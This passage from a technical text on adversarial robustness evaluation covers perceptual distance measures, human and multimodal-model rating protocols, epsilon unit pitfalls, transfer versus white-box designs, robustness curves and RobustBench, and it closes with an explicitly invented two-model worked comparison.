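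This seems to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found L2 to be a very poor measure of perceived change. The results differ because Sen and colleagues deliberately compared unlike changes, such as large changes to a few pixels and a faint shift of the whole picture. The six gradient attacks mostly produce similar noise, so its visibility depends largely on its amount. The attack strengths also ranged from imperceptible to very annoying, and almost any sensible measure would correlate well over that range. The agreement is probably looser near the threshold of visibility, where a limit has to work.

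### Where a low distance misleads

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so these attacks can fool it too. An attack that can follow the gradient of the distance may find an image that looks clearly different to people but barely changes AlexNet's features. LPIPS may also overstate a difference if faint noise strongly changes those features. The first error is more likely when the attack uses LPIPS as its constraint, because it then searches for images whose LPIPS distance is too low for how different they look.

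Laidlaw and colleagues' human test partly answers this objection. Two of their seven attacks searched under an LPIPS bound in this way, and the 0.94 correlation includes them. But those attacks were designed to cause wrong labels, and an attack designed to make a visible change at the lowest possible LPIPS would be a harder test.

Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS computed with a standard AlexNet did not separate attacks that keep the human label from attacks that change it, while LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network did. This need not conflict with the finding that ordinary AlexNet is the best guide to visibility, because a change can be easy to see without affecting the label. If grain on a picture of a frog and a faint deer's muzzle drawn over the frog are equally noticeable, a good measure of visibility should score them the same, even though only the muzzle threatens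 the label. An adversarially trained network relies more on features that people also use, which would explain why it responds more to the muzzle.

Even a low distance does not guarantee that the original label still fits. In a street photograph 224 pixels square, for example, a speed sign 20 pixels wide might change from 30 to 80. About 2% of the SSIM windows overlap the sign, so the average would stay near 0.98 even if similarity in those windows fell to zero. If the task is to read the sign, however, the correct answer would have changed. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance free of such conflicts would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, and their proof applies to perceptual distances as well.

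### SCOOTER, a protocol for asking people

The main argument for human tests is that computed scores have limits, but a careless human test can mislead too. If a small study finds no significant difference between attacked and untouched images, it may just have had too few participants. SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, therefore counts an attack as imperceptible only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between the average ratings of the two groups of images.

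Participants must first pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rate single images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each participant sees 50 untouched photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks. Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin of 0.2 after repeatedly drawing random groups of 50 from their first participants and checking how much the average rating of untouched photographs varied.

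They applied the protocol to six published attacks that have no pixel limit and aim to look natural. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In total, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Attacked images | Untouched images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
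| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed, with gaps more than five times the tolerance, although earlier work had described such attacks as imperceptible. A seventh attack, which looks for the smallest change that transfers between models, had a gap of 1.01 and fooled the target on only 3.6% of images.

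Participants in the studies of AdvPP and ACA trusted the untouched photographs less and took longer over each image, presumably because they could no longer rely on garish colours to identify the fakes. Comparing attacks only by the ratings of their attacked images would miss this shift.

Detection was easier in the study than it would be in daily life, because participants had just practised on altered images and half of what they saw was altered. Fazlija and colleagues also suspect that their robust target forced the attacks to make stronger changes than they would need against an ordinary model. None of the six is an FGSM-style attack, so the gaps don't show how easily people would notice noise at 8/255. The protocol would work just as well for such noise.

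Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 computed measures, including SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, with the ratings of individual images. The best overall was a learned quality score called TOPIQ. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv but below 0.3 for each of the other five attacks, including cAdv, where it was slightly negative. SSIM's correlation was only 0.07 for SemanticAdv, which changes hue and saturation, so SSIM's insensitivity to colour may be part of the reason.

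These figures are much lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.94, but the comparison is unfair in two ways. First, the measures compare an image with its original, which the participants never saw. A car that turns from red to blue has changed a lot but may still look perfectly natural. Second, individual ratings are noisy, and NCF's images had fewer than two each on average, too few for any measure to predict well. A shortage of ratings doesn't explain the result for AdvPP, whose images had about ten each and for which the best measure reached only 0.10.

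Scores for whole sets of images did no better. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures, most of which compare sets, and NCF ranked best even though people found it the most obvious. The number of images may have contributed, because one of the measures, a relative of FID, tends to give worse scores to small sets, and NCF succeeded on about 2,700 photographs while AdvPP succeeded on about 240.

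### Multimodal models as raters

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, whereas GPT-4o, a multimodal model OpenAI released in 2024, could rate a full set of nearly 3,000 images for about $5. Fazlija and colleagues gave it much the same instructions as their participants, one image at a time. It rated 96% of the untouched photographs as real. It flagged 89% to 95% of the attacked images from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was on the real side of the scale (+0.50), whereas people's was on the modified side (−0.52).

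GPT-4o is therefore useful for rejecting an attack early. If it flags nearly every image, people will probably notice the changes too, and a researcher can save the money a human study would cost. If it flags few images, that is much weaker evidence that people won't notice, since GPT-4o missed most of the images from the subtlest attack.

Chen and colleagues measured where such blind spots begin. They tested 20 multimodal models on pairs of images with gradually increasing damage, and asked each model whether the images differed in a specific way, such as blur. Models sometimes answered "yes" and then described the images as the same, so the researchers discarded contradictory answers and accepted a threshold only if the model also detected the difference at the next two levels. The twelve human participants adjusted the damage until they saw the image flicker.

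The table gives the average PSNR at the threshold. A higher figure means that the viewer noticed a fainter change.

| Kind of damage | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 32.0 dB | 32.0 dB | 31.9 dB |
| JPEG compression | 32.8 dB | 33.5 dB | 33.3 dB |
| Contrast | 30.4 dB | 24.4 dB | 24.0 dB |
| Colour saturation | 31.2 dB | 24.0 dB | 24.7 dB |
| Brightness | 27.6 dB | 18.6 dB | 19.1 dB |
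| Random noise | 41.2 dB | 30.6 dB | 29.6 dB |

GPT-4o was as good as people at noticing blur and slightly better at noticing compression. The largest gap between them was for random noise, the kind of damage most like FGSM's. People noticed noise when the typical change was about 2.2 brightness steps, while GPT-4o needed about 7.6. Even Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of the 20 models on noise, needed about 7.

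FGSM at 4/255 has a PSNR of 36 dB, which falls between the two thresholds. If attack noise behaves like random noise here, GPT-4o would pass images at 4/255 that careful observers can tell from the originals. Flicker makes small differences easy to see, so the human thresholds are strict. But people also used flicker to judge blur and compression, and they had no advantage over GPT-4o there. Flicker alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap for noise.

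Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their thresholds may be far lower, but a model's size and reputation are poor guides to its threshold. In an earlier contrast test by Chen and colleagues, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters responded to differences far more often than the 72-billion-parameter version. Anyone who wants to use a current model as a rater should first measure its threshold for the kind of noise under test, using pairs that people have already judged.

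That calibration should include attacked images as well as images with random noise. A multimodal model processes images with its own neural network, and adversarial noise that transfers to this network could change the model's judgment without changing what people see.

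## Making attacks comparable across models

Two studies can both report accuracy at 8/255 and still add very different amounts of noise to their images. The number alone doesn't show which scale it refers to, what happens to the image between the attack and the model, or how large the change is for that data.

### Brightness steps and model units

Most image models rescale colour values before the first layer. A common recipe for ImageNet subtracts the average of each colour and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. One unit after this division corresponds to only 0.225 before it. If an attack changes the rescaled values by up to 8/255, the real limit is therefore

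0.225 · 8/255 = 1.8/255.

If an attack applies a limit of 8/255 in rescaled units, its FGSM noise has a PSNR of 43 dB instead of 30 dB and is less than half as strong as the noise people first noticed on the panda. For a real limit of 8/255, the attack would need a limit of about 0.14 in the rescaled units.

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) used two families of networks with other input scales. VGG networks keep the 0 to 255 scale and subtract a fixed average from each colour channel, while Inception networks expect values from −1 to 1. The table shows what a limit of 8/255 means on each scale if someone enters it without converting it.

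| Scale the model expects | Limit entered | Real limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| −1 to 1 (Inception) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Divided by 0.225 | 8/255 | 1.8/255 |
| 0 to 255, minus an average (VGG) | 8/255 | 0.03/255 |

The VGG mistake is the largest but probably the easiest to notice, because the attack would hardly work. At 4/255 or 1.8/255, the attack still succeeds on many images, and the model looks more robust than it is.

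Rescaling also moves black and white away from 0 and 1. On the VGG scale, blue runs from about −104 to 151 and red from about −124 to 131. The attack software that Petrov and Hospedales used accepted only one minimum and maximum for all colours, so they converted the finished images back to the 0 to 255 scale, clipped them to the valid range and then to the pixel limit, and rounded them. A simpler solution is to treat the rescaling as the model's first layer, so that the attack works on the 0 to 1 scale for every model.

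### Resizing, cropping and rounding

Many models also resize and crop an image before classifying it. The usual code for ResNet-50 resizes it to 256 pixels square and keeps the central 224-pixel square, which removes 23% of the picture. Noise in the removed border is visible and counts towards the L2 size, but it never reaches the model.

Resizing an image blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by eight steps and lowers its neighbour by eight, an equal blend of the two doesn't change, but if it raises every pixel in a patch by eight steps, the change keeps its full strength. Resizing therefore weakens fine speckle more than broad patterns, which can favour one attack over another.

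Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They computed noise on ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method at 8/255 and tested it on nine other networks. Average accuracy was 86.16% without the networks' usual resizing and cropping and 87.79% with it, or about 12% fewer errors when these steps were included. Some of the difference may not come from the attack, since skipping these steps can also cause more mistakes on clean images.

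Rounding matters most for very faint noise. An attack computes fractions of a brightness step, but an ordinary 8-bit file stores whole steps, so a change of 0.4 steps disappears when someone saves the image. Petrov and Hospedales warn that the model's answer may then become correct again. Dong and colleagues report that for DeepDefense, an early CIFAR-10 defence, a change of at most about 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step, was enough to fool the model on half of the images. Saving the attacked versions of those images as 8-bit files would restore the originals exactly.

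Rounding can also push the perturbation over the limit. A limit of 0.03 is 7.65 steps, and a change of that size rounds to eight. A study can avoid both problems by setting the limit to a whole number of steps, rounding the attacked image, and using the rounded version to measure the perturbation and test the model. The file format should be lossless, because JPEG compression would change the values again.

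### Customary limits and what they mean for each dataset

Even with correct units, the same ε can be trivial on one dataset and destructive on another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the usual limits as 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They found no published reasons for these choices. On ImageNet, recent benchmarks use 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, depending on the kind of attack.

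To judge how large such limits are, Risse and colleagues searched each dataset for the two images from different classes with the smallest L-infinity distance between them.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs) | 0.27 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 |

They conclude that robustness at 0.3 is a reasonable goal for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs. The conflict starts at half the distance in the table, because an attacker who can change each image by that much can make the two identical. For the closest pair of traffic signs, that limit is only 0.035, or about 9/255.

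These distances show where a limit is certainly too high, but they can't show that a lower one is safe, because people may give an image a new label before it has turned into another image from the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand within a limit of 0.3 and changed the label people gave to about a quarter of them, even though the closest MNIST digits of different classes are 0.88 apart.

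L2 limits also need converting, because the same change per pixel gives a larger L2 distance on a larger image. FGSM noise at 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.7 on a 32-pixel colour image and 12.2 on a 224-pixel one. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image, gives the typical change per colour value, which is comparable across sizes. Dong and colleagues use this scaled L2 distance for ImageNet because the models in their benchmark take images of different sizes.

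The conversion shows how much customary L2 limits differ from the pixel limits used alongside them. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a typical change of 2.3/255, but a pixel limit of 8/255 for the same images. Li and colleagues use an L2 limit of 5 on ImageNet, a typical change of 3.3/255 for a 224-pixel image. The same L2 limit on a CIFAR-10 image would allow a typical change of 23/255, a level at which Borji's raters recognised only 63% of attacked images.

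### A separate attack on each model or one shared set

Researchers can compute a new white-box attack for each model, or they can compute one set of attacked images and test every model on it.

Attacking each model separately comes closest to finding its worst case. But each model is then tested on different images, even if the originals, the attack and ε are the same. The amount of noise can differ between the models, and so can the share of invalid images, especially if only one of the models is adversarially trained.

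With a shared set, every model is tested on the same pictures, and people need to check the labels only once. But the noise is tailored to the model used to compute it, the source. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks that work without full access to the target, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that how well an attack transfers depends on how similar the source and target are. A model can therefore score well on a shared set just because it is unlike the source.

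Li and colleagues ran a strong transfer attack at 8/255 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on ViT-B, a vision transformer, then tested other models on both sets of attacked images. Every model had labelled all the clean images correctly.

| Model tested | Type | Accuracy, ResNet-50 noise | Accuracy, ViT-B noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 7.92% | 36.40% |
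| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 28.52% | 33.66% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 47.66% | 23.26% |
| BEiT-B | Transformer | 36.82% | 15.60% |

Both transformers beat all three convolutional networks with noise from ResNet-50, but do worse than all three with noise from ViT-B. BEiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, falls from second place to last. Neither ranking measures how robust these models are in general.

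A shared set of attack images can even make an undefended model look better than a defended one. Wang and colleagues computed noise on ResNet-50 at 16/255 with the basic iterative method. An ordinary vision transformer mislabelled 7.5% of the resulting images, compared with 39.7% for an adversarially trained model. The defended model's error rate stayed close to 40% under many different attacks, so most of its errors probably occur on clean images too. Under OPS, the strongest attack in the same part of the benchmark, the transformer did worse, mislabelling 90.6% of the images compared with 60.9% for the defended model.

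### Crossing the two designs

The two designs are more informative together. Dong and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models directly with the basic iterative method and also tested them on noise computed on a model trained with TRADES. In both tests, each pixel could change by at most 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Noise from the model itself | Noise from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
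| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| ADP, a group of networks that vote | 94.1% | 12.2% | 71.4% |

The three models perform almost equally well on the shared set. Under direct attack, one has no robustness at this limit, one has a little, and one classifies almost half the images correctly. A researcher who used only the shared images might conclude that adversarial training achieves nothing.

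A full crossing tests every model on noise from every model, including itself, giving a square grid with the white-box results on the diagonal. Croce and colleagues made such grids for the models in their collection, using FGSM and ten-step PGD. Noise transferred well between ordinary networks, between robust ones, and from ordinary networks to robust ones. It transferred poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones, which fits the result for ResNet-56 above.

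Where the low scores fall in the grid helps to explain them. If a model does badly only on its own noise, it has a weakness that other models don't share. If it also does badly on noise from similar architectures, they probably share the weakness. A model that does better on its own noise than on noise from others may have gradients that mislead the attack, as Inception v3 did after one-step adversarial training.

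A researcher can combine all of a model's results image by image into a final score. This doesn't make the pictures equal, so the researcher should also report the results for the shared sets separately.

### Accuracy curves and smallest perturbations

A single limit ε on the size of the change can give a misleading ranking, even with identical units and a strong attack on each model. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) therefore proposes measuring robustness over the whole range of ε. For each ε, the curve shows the share of test images for which some change within ε produces a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues plot the same information as accuracy, which starts at the model's accuracy on unmodified images and falls as ε grows.

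Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that fools the model. One run per image gives the whole curve, because a researcher can count how many of these changes fall within any ε. For attacks with a fixed limit, such as PGD, Dong and colleagues search for the smallest successful limit on each image. If PGD fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, they try 6/255 next, and so on. This search assumes that an attack that works at one limit also works at every higher one, which isn't always true of FGSM.

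Many papers report only the median smallest perturbation, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench* is the ε at which half of the attacks succeed. It can be read from the curve of robust accuracy against ε by fixing the success rate and finding the matching ε. In Dong and colleagues' results for adversarial training with PGD, the median is 0.030 and accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) is 48.3%, so the two numbers describe nearly the same point on the curve. For TRADES, the median is 0.037 and accuracy at 8/255 is 56.8%.

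The average smallest perturbation uses the whole accuracy curve and equals the area under it if images that the model gets wrong without an attack count as zero. But very different models can have the same area. One might fail on every image at 4/255, while another gets half the clean images wrong and withstands everything up to 8/255 on the rest. Cinà and colleagues also advise against comparing areas directly between models, because clean accuracy affects the area.

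The accuracy of the curves depends on how well the attack works. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. A comparison of two models should use the same code and the same number of gradient calculations for both.

Risse and colleagues tested five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained in different ways, and found clear reversals in their ranking between perturbation limits. The "provable loss" method minimises a mathematical bound on the worst possible loss. The two margin methods are designed to keep the boundary between classes away from the training images. The table gives error rates under PGD.

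| Pixel limit | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Provable loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin for several distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but the provable method beats it by a wide margin at both 4/255 and 8/255. Rankings can therefore reverse within the range of limits that papers normally use. These networks have only two convolutional layers and are weak by current standards, so the result doesn't show how often rankings reverse among the best models.

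Dong and colleagues found another reversal, in which TRADES was more accurate than adversarial training with PGD at an attack strength of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. This reversal matters less in practice because 0.15 is about 38/255, and many CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels at that strength.

Risse and colleagues also proved that one can construct two classifiers whose ranking reverses between any chosen values of ε. The curves for two of their models bent close to the limit used in training, which might mean that training had moved the class boundaries just far enough to pass the test. Of 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported results at only one limit. The main obstacle to using curves is the amount of computation, because a strong attack has to run many times on every image.

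### What RobustBench fixes and leaves open

RobustBench solves several of these problems by applying the same rules to every entry. The pixel limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' scores, and they list clean accuracy and any extra training data beside the result. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

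A model must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These conditions exclude defences that standard attacks can't test reliably, including purifiers such as DiffPure that add random noise.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if its random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced this check after testing a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and repeating the random search from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4%. For most models the score is very stable. In four test cases reported in *RobustBench* (2020), repeated runs with different random seeds varied by less than 0.02 points.

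ImageNet models differ in their resizing, cropping and resolution, and the benchmark allows these differences. The same source acknowledges that this makes the attacks "not fully comparable" and treats preprocessing as part of the model's design. Different software versions also changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images in the fixed set.

The benchmark doesn't check how people would label the attacked images. Croce and colleagues assume that the usual limits preserve the true label, but Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images among those that one strong model misclassified at 8/255. Each main leaderboard also uses only one limit and has no matched-noise control. A separate leaderboard tests ordinary image damage, but it averages over 15 types at five strengths, so its scores can't be used to estimate how much of an attack's effect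 is due to noise.

These rules are still the main standard for white-box tests. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, covers 186 RobustBench models, the best of which has 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also compares the models' clean accuracy with that of undefended models, which the leaderboard does not do. Across the four groups of models, defended ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one.

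Benchmarks for transfer attacks follow a different convention. Wang and colleagues' study, also from 2026, uses a shared set of 1,000 ImageNet images, noise generated on ResNet-50 and a limit of 16/255. This limit is four times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet, which lowers the PSNR of FGSM images by 12 dB. Scores from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

### A worked comparison of two invented models

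Suppose two teams publish defended photograph classifiers. Model A has a robust accuracy of 82% "at 8/255" and model B has 48%. Both models and all the numbers below are invented.

A reader checks the code and finds that team A applied its limit after dividing by 0.225, so the real limit was 1.8/255. The reader then attacks both models on the same 1,000 photographs with the same white-box PGD code, working on the 0 to 1 scale and rounding every attacked image to whole brightness steps. As a control, the reader also tests each model with random noise of the same typical size as its PGD noise.

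| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 82% | 48% |
| Clean photographs | 94% | 88% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 81% | 78% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 70% | 67% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50% | 48% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 27% | 34% |
| Random noise matched to PGD at 8/255 | 82% | 87% |
| Random noise matched to PGD at 12/255 | 60% | 85% |

Measuring the attack limits for both models in the same units reduces A's lead at 8/255 from 34 points to two. The full curve shows that A leads at low limits, but B leads at 12/255. The medians alone would put A slightly ahead, at 8/255 compared with roughly 7.6/255 for B.

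The noise control helps explain why the curves cross. At 12/255, model A loses 67 points, 34 of them from ordinary noise, while model B loses 54, only three of them from noise. Training on grainy photographs would probably help model A but do little for B.

People who don't know the purpose of the study then label all the photographs, both clean and attacked at 8/255. They recognise the clean versions, but 20 of the images attacked through A and 130 of those attacked through B no longer fit their labels. This gap is plausible if B relies more than A on features that people use.

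Removing different photographs for each model would make the comparison unfair, since one model might keep more of the easy ones. The reader therefore removes every photograph that produced an invalid image for either model. Ten photographs did so for both, which leaves 1,000 − (20 + 130 − 10) = 860. Among the 140 removed, A had given the original label to 65 and B to 13. The corrected scores at 8/255 are

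model A: (500 − 65) / 860 = 50.6%

model B: (480 − 13) / 860 = 54.3%.

Model B now leads by almost four points at the limit where it had trailed by two. The lead is 32 photographs, so it would be worth confirming on a larger test set before relying on it. The results at 12/255 would need their own label check, because more images are likely to lose their content at that limit. Model A may still be the better choice where attacks are rare, since it makes half as many mistakes on clean photographs.
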